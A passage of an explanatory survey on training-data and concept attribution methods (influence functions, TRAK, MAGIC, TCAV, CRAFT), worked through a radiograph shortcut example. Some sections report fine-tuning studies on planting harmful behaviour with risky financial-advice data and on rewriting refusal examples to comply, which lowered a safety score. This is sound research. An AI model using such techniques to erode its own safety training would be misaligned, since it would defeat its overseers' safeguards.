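*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes needed. One pass can handle any weighted sum of test losses, so the method runs passes on carefully chosen sums and reconstructs the separate scores from them. With 100 passes for 500 test images, it had an LDS of 0.45, compared with 0.91 for all 500 passes. On a language model with 92 million parameters, the figures were 0.55 and 0.995. Using a fifth of the passes therefore loses a lot of accuracy. But if the engineer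 wants to know which training images matter for pre-puberty radiographs in general, she can add up the losses on those radiographs and get the exact derivative of the sum in one pass.

### What the methods need, and how far they scale

A heat map requires only the network and the radiograph. Every training-point ranking method also requires the training data, so a hospital that buys a finished network can't rank training points unless the vendor shares the data. MAGIC and full TracIn also require a record of the training run.

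For language models, the number of parameters is no longer the main limit. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. It found that the patterns of influence changed considerably with model size, so a ranking from a small model may not hold for a larger one. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran GradDot, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model using four GPUs.

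That speed test used 512 passages of 512 tokens each, about 260,000 tokens in all, while pretraining corpora contain trillions. Computing a gradient for every passage in such a corpus takes about as much computation as training on it once, so researchers usually score a preselected part of the data.

Liu and colleagues tested accuracy on smaller models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. On the smallest model, scores from a method that traces influence through the AdamW optimizer's updates had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the true effects of leaving passages out. MAGIC's scores had a correlation of 0.833 and took longer to compute. These are among the few direct comparisons with leave-one-out retraining on language models, and they cover a short period of further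 training, not the original pretraining.

Swapping the roles of the training and test examples can also save computation. The swap leaves the influence formula unchanged because the Hessian is symmetric. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use this in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They briefly train one copy of a model towards its own output and another away from it, then rank the training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. After an initial estimate of the curvature, the method needs only each passage's loss, not its gradient, for each new output. When they removed the top-ranked passages for four outputs and retrained, the loss on those outputs rose more than when they removed the passages chosen by competing methods. However, the score is an absolute value, so it can't separate passages that helped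 from passages that hurt.

| Method | What the score estimates | Needs, besides the model and training data | Largest language model in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The effect of removal itself | One training run per example | 7 billion parameters, 50 removals |
| EK-FAC influence | Removal, near a minimum | Every example's gradient, curvature of each layer | 110 billion, speed only |
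| GradDot | Influence without the Hessian | Every example's gradient | 110 billion, speed only |
| TracIn | Fall in test loss when training used the example | Gradients at several checkpoints | 4 billion |
| Data Shapley | Average contribution over all subsets | Training runs on a great many subsets | Approximations only |
| Datamodels | Best linear prediction from random subsets | Tens of thousands of training runs or more | BERT, about 0.1 billion |
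| TRAK | Datamodels, through a linear approximation | Shortened gradients, ideally from several trained networks | 4 billion |
| SOURCE | Removal, followed through segments of training | Checkpoints, gradients and curvature | 4 billion |
| MAGIC | Exact derivative through one training run | The full record of a smooth run, one backward pass per test example | 2 billion |
| Reversed influence | Influence with the two examples swapped | Two briefly retrained copies, every example's loss | GPT-2-style |

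The 4-billion figures come from Yu and colleagues, who ran TracIn, TRAK and SOURCE on fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B to test whether these methods could retrieve the documents from which the model had learned a fact. With 12,282 radiographs and a modest network, the engineer could run most of the methods in the table. TRAK or an EK-FAC influence function would be a sensible first choice unless the developers had planned for MAGIC, and she could use a few hundred training runs to measure the chosen method's LDS for her own network.

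## When do training-point rankings mislead?

Every method in the last section ranks all 12,282 radiographs, however poor its estimates are, so the engineer always gets a top ten. The scores alone don't justify concluding that the network's output would change without those images, or that the network learned the shortcut from their tags. The formula may not fit the network, and the effect of one image may be smaller than the random variation between training runs. Even an exact score measures the effect of a whole image, so it can't separate the effect of the tag from that of the bones or anything else in the image.

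### What the derivation assumes

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets both conditions and has only one minimum, but deep networks usually don't meet them.

Suppose a model of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 outputs the sum of its two parameters. Any pair that adds up to 4 minimises the loss. Raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so the loss has zero curvature in that direction and its Hessian has no inverse. A network with more parameters than training examples has many such directions. It also has many minima, and the one it reaches depends on where training starts.

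Developers also tend to stop training early, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. Suppose the one-parameter version of the model stops at 3 on its way to 4. If we remove the 1 and train to the end, the estimate rises to 5. Half of that rise comes from the further training, which would have taken the estimate to 4 even with all four numbers.

Damping is the usual way to make the Hessian invertible, but it can also change the ranking. In the last section's two-parameter example, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the two training examples scored 0.1 and 5. With damping of $\lambda=1$, they score 0.09 and 0.45. With $\lambda=100$, they score 0.009 and 0.005, which reverses their order and matches GradDot's ranking.

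### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

| Part of the gap | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm start | The formula starts from the trained parameters, while retraining starts afresh |
| Proximity | Damping penalises any move away from the trained parameters |
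| Non-convergence | Training stopped before it reached a minimum |
| Linearisation | The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line |
| Solver | The software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian |

They measured each part on models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model, deleting 20 random training examples one at a time. For logistic regression, all five parts were small. For the neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the gap, and the last two were usually at least ten times smaller.

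Linearisation and solver error are true approximation errors. The other three parts arise because the formula describes a different change from leave-one-out retraining. Bae and colleagues call the result of that change the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Starting from the trained parameters $\theta^s$, it finds the parameters that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

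$D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the trained network's prediction. The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third is the damping. Together, the terms describe how the network would change if it had to fit $z$ less well while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values.

For the four numbers, with the estimate at 4 and no damping, the PBRF for the number 10 is 2, the same as removing the 10 and retraining. With damping of $\lambda=1$, the PBRF is 3.14. The damped influence function gives 3.25, which is close to the damped PBRF but far from the retrained value of 2.

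The same thing happened in real networks. For five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, influence estimates had correlations of −0.55 to 0.45 with the actual change in test loss after retraining from scratch, and 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF. These correlations compare the values themselves. Rank correlations with the PBRF, which matter to someone who reads only the ranking, were lower for some networks, down to 0.52.

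Critics had called influence functions fragile. Bae and colleagues reply that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), and that this is often good enough. Finding mislabelled images, for example, doesn't require knowing exactly what retraining without them would do. They also argue that, for a network that stopped training early, the PBRF is a better target than leave-one-out retraining, which mixes the effect of the removal with the effect of training for longer.

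This is a fair defence of using the ranking to decide which radiographs to look at, but it doesn't support predicting that deleting those images and retraining will remove the error. The PBRF keeps the network close to its current predictions on the training images, including thousands with tags, so it describes a network that still has the shortcut.

Methods that follow the training run don't need to assume that training converged, but they do need an accurate description of the run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the main error in an existing method came from assuming plain gradient descent when the developers had used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's updates and carries momentum from step to step. For GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia text, the rank correlation between the method's scores and the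 true effect of leaving an example out of one training step was 0.37 under the wrong assumption and 0.73 with AdamW's actual updates. For a small image network with a high learning rate, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.015 to 0.09. The method uses a straight-line approximation for each step, which is less accurate when the step is large, and the errors add up over the rest of training.

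### Noise in retraining

Even knowing the leave-one-out effects exactly might not give the engineer a usable ranking. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) retrained small image classifiers with one training image removed at a time. They repeated each removal with ten random seeds and kept five checkpoints from each run. The effect of removing an image often varied between runs by more than its average size.

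Nguyen and colleagues used p-values to summarise how a training image's measured effect on a test image varied across training runs. A high p-value means the measured effect could easily be noise around zero. When the random starting parameters varied, the average p-value was 0.33 for a digit classifier and 0.69 for a classifier of small photographs. When only the order of the training images varied, the digit classifier's average fell to 0.025, but the photograph classifier's was still 0.49. Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect across runs, which were rare.

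The training sets had only 150 and 500 images. The problem is probably worse for the 12,282 radiographs, because a single image will usually matter less in a larger set, while the variation between runs may not shrink in proportion.

A ranking can be stable even when the effects it estimates are not. In the digit experiment with random starting parameters, GradCos scores had an average p-value of 0.003, so they hardly varied from run to run, although the actual effects of removing training points did. If the engineer recomputes her ranking on a second network and gets the same top ten, she learns that the method is repeatable, but not whether removing those images would have a repeatable effect.

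In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) consider how removing an example changes the distribution of outputs over training runs, which can shift in both its average and its spread. In a small regression task, removing one example moved the average most, while removing a different example changed the distribution most. Removing the second example barely moved the average but made the retrained models disagree much more, so an ordinary ranking would miss it.

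They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate what unrolled differentiation gives after long training, even if the loss has more than one minimum. This may explain why influence functions sometimes work on networks that break the original assumptions. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), however, finds that influence functions match the average effect over training runs only under overly simple conditions that often don't hold in practice. Both can be right, because the first result is about long training and may not apply well to a network whose training stopped early.

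### Examples that act together

With a second 10 added to the four numbers, the data are 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, and the mean is 5.2. Removing one 10 lowers the mean to 4, a shift of −1.2. Removing both lowers it to 2, a shift of −3.2, more than twice as large as the first. The influence function predicts −0.96 for each 10 and −1.92 for the pair, which is 60% of the pair's true shift.

A shortcut can greatly widen the gap between the summed effects of removing images one at a time and the effect of removing them together. Suppose a network learns to use a radiograph tag whenever at least 100 training images have one. If thousands of images are tagged, removing any one of them changes nothing, so their true leave-one-out effects are all zero and sum to zero. But if all of them are removed, the network no longer learns the shortcut. Occlusion fails in the same way when a radiograph has two identical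 tags, because covering either one leaves the other visible.

Sums of scores can still be useful for comparing groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the predicted effects of removing groups correlated well with the actual effects across many kinds of groups and several real datasets, even where the predicted effects were far from the right size. If the engineer adds up the scores of each hospital's radiographs, she might therefore rank the hospitals correctly even if the totals are wrong. But the paper's theoretical analysis shows that the correlation depends on properties of the data and needn't hold in general. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more of the training set, so the formula is least accurate for large groups.

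Removing a training example can even change which other examples exist. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own outputs and the rewards they receive, so an early example affects what the model later produces and learns from. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways of removing an example. We can replay the recorded run without it, leaving all later data unchanged, or we can let the altered model collect new data. Rege describes a case in which the two removals have effects of opposite sign, and proves that replays alone can't in general reveal the effect of collecting new data. Standard attribution methods assume a fixed dataset, so for a language model trained with reinforcement learning they can at best estimate the effect under replay.

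### Removing a property from the corpus

So far the standard of comparison has been retraining without particular examples. That is hard to do for the pretraining of a language model, so earlier studies mostly looked at whether the top-ranked texts seemed relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, built a test in which they knew where the model had learned something:

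1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and find every training sentence that has it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences.
3. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Rank the training sentences for those questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The third step is important because models can learn a construction from related ones. If the filtered model still gets the question right, the removed sentences weren't necessary, and a ranking that omits them may be correct.

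The models had the GPT-2 architecture and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical:

- *Existential "there"*, as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- *Reflexives*, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself".
- *Wh-islands*, which are limits on moving question words.
- *Negative polarity items*, such as "anymore", which need a negation or something similar in the sentence.

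Filtering worked well for most of these. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on negative polarity items fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Existential "there" was the exception, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences.

The fifth property was knowledge of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact, Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mention both entities, and also those that mention only one if it was fairly rare. Filtering had a much smaller effect here, lowering accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points. Only 52 facts from the general corpus and 261 from a separate model trained on Wikipedia met the condition in the third step.

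They ranked about five million sentences with K-FAC, TrackStar and GradSim. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, while GradSim compares gradients without correcting for curvature. Each test question has a correct and an incorrect version, so they subtracted a sentence's score for the incorrect version from its score for the correct one. This cancels much of the score that comes from what the two versions share. The table compares the best result of the three methods for the largest models with BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

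| Property | Share of the top ten with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | up to 86% | Lower |
| Wh-islands | up to about 51% | About the same |
| Negative polarity items | up to about 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest, so correcting for curvature seems to help even though its assumptions don't hold.

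BM25, a keyword search, found every one of the reflexives, but this is weak evidence against influence functions. The task is easy for BM25 because the two versions of a question differ only in a word such as "himself" or "herself". BM25 also ignores the model, so it would return the same list for a model that had never learned reflexives. Its perfect score shows that it finds relevant sentences, not that it measures influence. The comparison on facts, however, is unfair to BM25. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so after the subtraction BM25 searches for "France" alone. It improved substantially when it used only the correct version.

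Yu and colleagues found a similar advantage for keyword search (BM25) when they tested invented facts, which a model could have learned only from documents the researchers wrote. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC recovered 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK recovered fewer than 10% and EK-FAC recovered 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the question, TRAK recovered almost none of the right ones. BM25 still performed well, helped by the unique names in the invented facts.

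### Is partial evidence an error?

For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences that mention only one entity could still have influenced the model's answer. For a fact linking Warsaw and Poland, sentences that mention only Warsaw make "Warsaw" a more likely answer to questions about cities in general, and they far outnumber sentences that mention both. A reader who expects the list to contain the source of the fact would call most of it wrong, including sentences that may have affected the answer.

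The study contains some direct evidence that what a model learns about one city can change its answers about another. The full model had got the capital of the Czech Republic wrong, but after the filter removed "Warsaw", the model correctly answered Prague, apparently because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

The scoring was also stricter than the filter. For rarer entities, the filter removed even sentences with a single mention, but the scoring never counted these as hits. Some "misses" may therefore be among the sentences whose removal made the model lose the fact.

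The grammatical results have the same ambiguity. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Sindlinger and colleagues found a connection of this kind in most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the target property.

Other sentences look more like errors of the method. About 22% of the top-ranked texts for facts were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scores dividing each gradient by its norm, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. A different normalisation would probably have ranked fewer fragments highly without any change in the model.

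Yu and colleagues identified another source of error, which is easiest to see in single tokens. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, and the negative log-odds of a token with predicted probability $p$ have gradients in the same direction but of different sizes:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

If the model predicts the decisive token with a probability of 0.99, that token's gradient is scaled by one minus the probability, or 0.01, so it contributes almost nothing to the score. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes its contribution further, because most of the other tokens are uninformative. In one test with 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and misleading documents mixed in, GradDot recovered 1% of the right documents, although the gradients contained enough information to find them all. Yu and colleagues recovered all of them by switching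 to log-odds gradients and keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens.

Models do sometimes generalise from indirect evidence, but that explanation can also be an excuse for a bad ranking. To tell which, we could retrain the model with only the single-mention sentences removed and see whether it loses the fact. Because retraining is noisy, this would take several runs, and Sindlinger and colleagues used just one random seed for each model.

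### Acting on the ranking

If the top-ranked examples cause a behaviour, removing them should weaken it. Rosser and Lee (2026) tested this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, giving both sides of a question, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and fine-tuned again.

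For every behaviour except refusal, removing the top-ranked training examples was generally no better than removing the same number at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't stop the model from validating feelings.

The ranking methods were only part of the problem. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours, although some were weaker and refusal didn't increase at all. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had acquired many of these habits before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-like data would elicit them. A ranking can only include examples from the data it is given. If a behaviour comes from an earlier stage of training, some examples will still rank highest, but the ones that caused the behaviour won't be among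 them.

They also ran a test with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

| Examples removed | Financial examples among them | Harmful answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
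| Ranked by EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Ranked by model activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Chosen by a language model that read them | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but removing the examples it picked helped much less. It seems to have picked the bad examples that mattered less, although an influence score is meant to find those that matter most. This was a single test, but it had a clear right answer, and reading the text worked better than computing gradients.

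In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether weak effects were due to the examples selected or to the intervention applied to them. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four open models, and then deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. They mainly tried to change abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Deleting and reweighting had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting increased or decreased abstention as intended, and had a larger effect than rewriting random examples.

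They found a similar pattern for refusal in one of the models. The table shows that model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The score started at 0.841.

| What they did | To examples ranked as promoting refusal | To random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Doubled their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrote answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |
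| Rewrote answers to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |

Deleting the examples scored as promoting refusal did not reduce refusal more than random deletion did, and doubling their weight did not increase it. Both effects should have appeared if the influence scores were right. The examples the ranking selected were good ones to rewrite to teach the model something new, although on one other benchmark, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones.

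Luo and colleagues caution that rewriting a training answer doesn't test the influence estimate, because the new answer has a different gradient. For example, a question about an unanswerable topic is a good place to teach abstention even if its original answer had no effect on the model. Rewriting also doesn't always change the model's behavior. When Rosser and Lee removed bold markers from training documents, the model used bold as often as before, though that result may depend on which documents they changed.

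These failures mostly concern broad habits. For particular outputs, Berdoz and colleagues found that removing the passages they ranked highest raised the loss more than removing those ranked highest by competing methods. On a different benchmark, Yu and colleagues changed the loss, which made the effect of removing top-ranked examples up to 4.9 times as large. A ranking therefore seems more likely to identify examples worth deleting when the output is narrow and few examples could have produced it.

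### Do different methods agree?

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, or shared words. Scores from methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and varied by task, though it was similar across models.

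Schoenegger and Roth conclude that each kind captures a different notion of influence, and suggest combining them. That is reasonable for methods meant only to measure similarity. But several gradient methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, the effect of removal, and where they disagree at least one must be wrong. Agreement isn't strong evidence that they are right, either. Two methods that use cross-entropy gradients will both give little weight to tokens the model predicts confidently, so the engineer learns less from a second gradient method than from a few retraining runs.

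### Which property of the example mattered?

Suppose the ranking is accurate and a tagged pre-puberty hand comes first. It shares the tag and bone structure with the hand in the test image, and perhaps also the exposure and position on the film. The score combines all these similarities into a single number, so it doesn't show how much the tag contributed. The engineer may still conclude that the tag is why the image ranks first, because the tag is easy to see. Checking whether the top-ranked images share the test image's class, as is common, doesn't show whether that conclusion is right.

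Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that a readable description of the top-ranked examples is only a hypothesis about why they scored highly. They discuss Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a small language model. Deleting the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by a third but damaged the model's general ability.

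Training documents scored highly against the toxic test sentences for several unrelated reasons. Some contained toxic passages. Others only shared common function words with the test sentences, or were harmless texts with a few isolated tokens that had extreme scores. Coalson and colleagues subtracted the scores for non-toxic sentences and then, during training, penalised only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, which made up about 2% of the text. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

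The engineer can use the same kind of subtraction by ranking the training images once for her radiograph with the tag and once for a copy with the tag covered, then checking which scores change most. The effect of whatever the two versions share, such as the bones, should largely cancel out.

Covering the tag on a training image and recomputing its score is less reliable. The network has learned to associate tags with pre-puberty hands, so it may misclassify the altered image. The image would then have a high loss and a large gradient, which could raise its score even though the tag was what mattered. A safer test is to cover the tags on all the training images and train a new network. If pasting a tag onto a test image no longer changes the prediction, the tags in the training data caused the shortcut. She can run this experiment without a ranking, but only if she already suspects the tag.

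## How does post hoc concept attribution work?

An engineer who suspects that a network relies on the hospital tag can test this without training another network. Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV, lets her test any concept she can illustrate with example images. Their main example tests whether a network that recognises zebras is sensitive to stripes.

### TCAV step by step

For a chosen layer $l$, let $f_l(x)$ be the layer's activations for an image $x$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$.

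1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped fabrics, and a set of random images. To test which concepts mattered for the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the layer's activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary consists of the activations $a$ for which $w\cdot a+b=0$.
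4. Take the vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the concept images, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV, $v_C=w/\lVert w\rVert$.
5. For each zebra image, compute the directional derivative of the zebra score along the CAV.
6. Count the share of zebra images with a positive derivative.
7. Repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores consistently differ from 0.5.

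The derivative in the fifth step is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

and the TCAV score in the sixth, with $X_k$ for the set of images of class $k$, is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k: S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose the layer has only two activations, which average (4, 5) for striped images and (1, 1) for random ones. A quick way to get a CAV, without training a classifier, is to subtract the random average from the striped one. The difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the zebra score at some zebra image is (1, −0.5), the derivative along the CAV is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Moving the activations by 0.1 in the "stripes" direction would therefore raise the zebra score by about 0.02. Wenkmann and Garreau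 (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend this shortcut when the direction itself matters, and cite a measurement in which it was about 46 times faster than the usual classifier.

The seventh step is necessary because any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if the "concept" images were chosen at random. A meaningless direction should score about 0.5 on average. Kim and colleagues found that the "dotted" concept sometimes scored high for zebras, and that the test removed those results. But a concept can pass the test even if its effect is small. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors away from 0.5.

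### Five zebras

Suppose five zebra images have derivatives of 0.8, 0.3, 0.01, 0.02 and −0.5 along "stripes". Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The mean derivative is only 0.126. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) treats this mean as a continuous version of TCAV.

The two numbers differ because the TCAV score uses only the signs of the derivatives. Two of the four positive derivatives come from images whose zebra score hardly responds to stripes. A slightly different CAV could turn both negative, which would halve the TCAV score to 0.4 but lower the mean only to 0.114. But the mean can hide strong effects that cancel out, such as +0.5 on one image and −0.5 on another. It is best to look at the individual derivatives. Neither number measures what percentage of the zebra score comes from stripes.

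A derivative of exactly zero doesn't count as positive either. If a zebra is already so striped that the network's response has saturated, adding more stripes doesn't change the response, and the image counts against the concept. Saturation causes the same failure in the gradient maps of feature attribution.

The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. In many classifiers, the class scores are a linear function of the last layer before them. The gradient is then the same for every image, so at that layer a CAV's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The score can take intermediate values only at earlier layers, where the gradient varies from image to image. However, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) warn in *CRAFT* that the derivatives get noisier the further the layer is from the output.

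### Reading information out and using it

The classifier in the third step is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. If the probe is accurate on new images, the layer contains information about the property that a linear function can read out. Attributing the model's output to the property also means claiming that the output depends on that information.

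The two can come apart completely. Keep the two-activation layer and its CAV of (0.6, 0.8), but let the zebra score be

$$h(a)=4a_1-3a_2$$

The gradient is (4, −3) for every image, so the derivative along "stripes" is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The average striped activations, (4, 5), and the average random activations, (1, 1), both get a zebra score of 1. A probe could therefore separate striped from random images perfectly even if the network's zebra score doesn't change along the "stripes" direction.

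*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the classifier's accuracy to answer the first question and the derivatives to answer the second. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours did well at every layer of an image network, while those for people and objects improved in later layers. These results show where in the network classifiers can detect each concept, but not which predictions depend on it.

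Even the derivatives only describe movement along a direction, which may also stand for something that tends to occur together with the concept.

### Checking TCAV against a known answer

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks they had trained to classify pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written on each picture. In one training set, the caption always named the right class. In the others, each caption had some chance, up to 100%, of being replaced by a random word. To find out what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on test pictures with the captions removed.

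All four networks relied mainly on the picture to classify cabs, but some relied on the caption to classify cucumbers. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" followed this pattern closely. Fifty people who looked at heat maps from the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

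This is good evidence that TCAV can detect a shortcut when someone tests for that shortcut. The experimenters planted the captions, so they knew which two concepts to test. They used only three classes, and the accuracy drop only approximately measures what a network relies on.

The researchers also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 1, one type of aneurysm had a fairly high score, although doctors associate it with grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the score suggested a possible reason. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight for grade 1.

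### Finding concepts without a list

TCAV tests only the concepts that people supply. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, addressed this with ACE, which takes its candidate concepts from the images. ACE cuts about 50 images of a class into segments at three levels of detail, from small patches of texture to whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, records the network's activations for it, and clusters segments with similar activations. After discarding outliers, it treats each cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

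The highest-scoring concept for an image network's "basketball" class was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training images and found jerseys in 48. They also pasted segments from each class's four most important concepts at random positions on blank images. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class.

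The collages are evidence about the network, while the tests with people check whether the clusters make sense. Participants picked the odd segment out of a group 99% of the time. When they were asked to describe a cluster in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. So people could see that the segments belonged together, but often disagreed about what to call them.

ACE puts each segment in a single cluster, so a segment showing both a jersey and a ball can't count as an example of both. It also discards rare patterns as outliers, so it might discard the hospital tag if only a handful of radiographs had it.

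CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, lets a piece of an image contain several concepts. It takes random crops from images that the network assigned to a class, including ones it got wrong, and puts their activations in a matrix $A$ with one row per crop. It then approximates $A$ as a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

$$\min_{U\ge0,\;W\ge0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-UW^\top\rVert_F^2$$

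Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Suppose a layer has three activations and the method has found the concepts (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). A crop with activations (2, 5, 1) is two parts the first concept and one part the second. Because no entry of $U$ or $W$ is negative, one concept can't cancel another, which tends to produce concepts that look like parts of an object.

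To score the concepts, CRAFT multiplies each amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when all the other concepts are held fixed. If the class score is the sum of the first and third activations, the random multipliers $M_1$ and $M_2$ turn it into

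$$2M_1+M_2$$

The variances of the two terms are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. TCAV would count both concepts as positive for this crop, but the Sobol index has no sign. If the score were the first activation minus the third, the indices would still be 0.8 and 0.2, although the third activation would now lower the score.

When a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer, where the network has merged fewer things together. It can also compute a heat map showing where in an image each concept occurs.

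Fel and colleagues tested whether these explanations helped people predict a network's answers on new images. For a network that told huskies from wolves, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations did 1.53 times as well as people without any. The best heat map method reached 1.34 and ACE 1.15. For two species of fox, no method helped. The husky result shows that people can learn something useful from the concepts, but Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that it doesn't show the concepts describe how the network reached its answers.

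### Sparse autoencoders

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats all the methods for finding concepts as dictionary learning, in which each method approximates activations as combinations of learned vectors. The methods differ in which combinations they allow. ACE's clustering allows only one vector per activation, and CRAFT allows any combination without negative weights.

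A sparse autoencoder uses a neural network $\psi$ to compute the amounts, and allows only a few of them to be non-zero:

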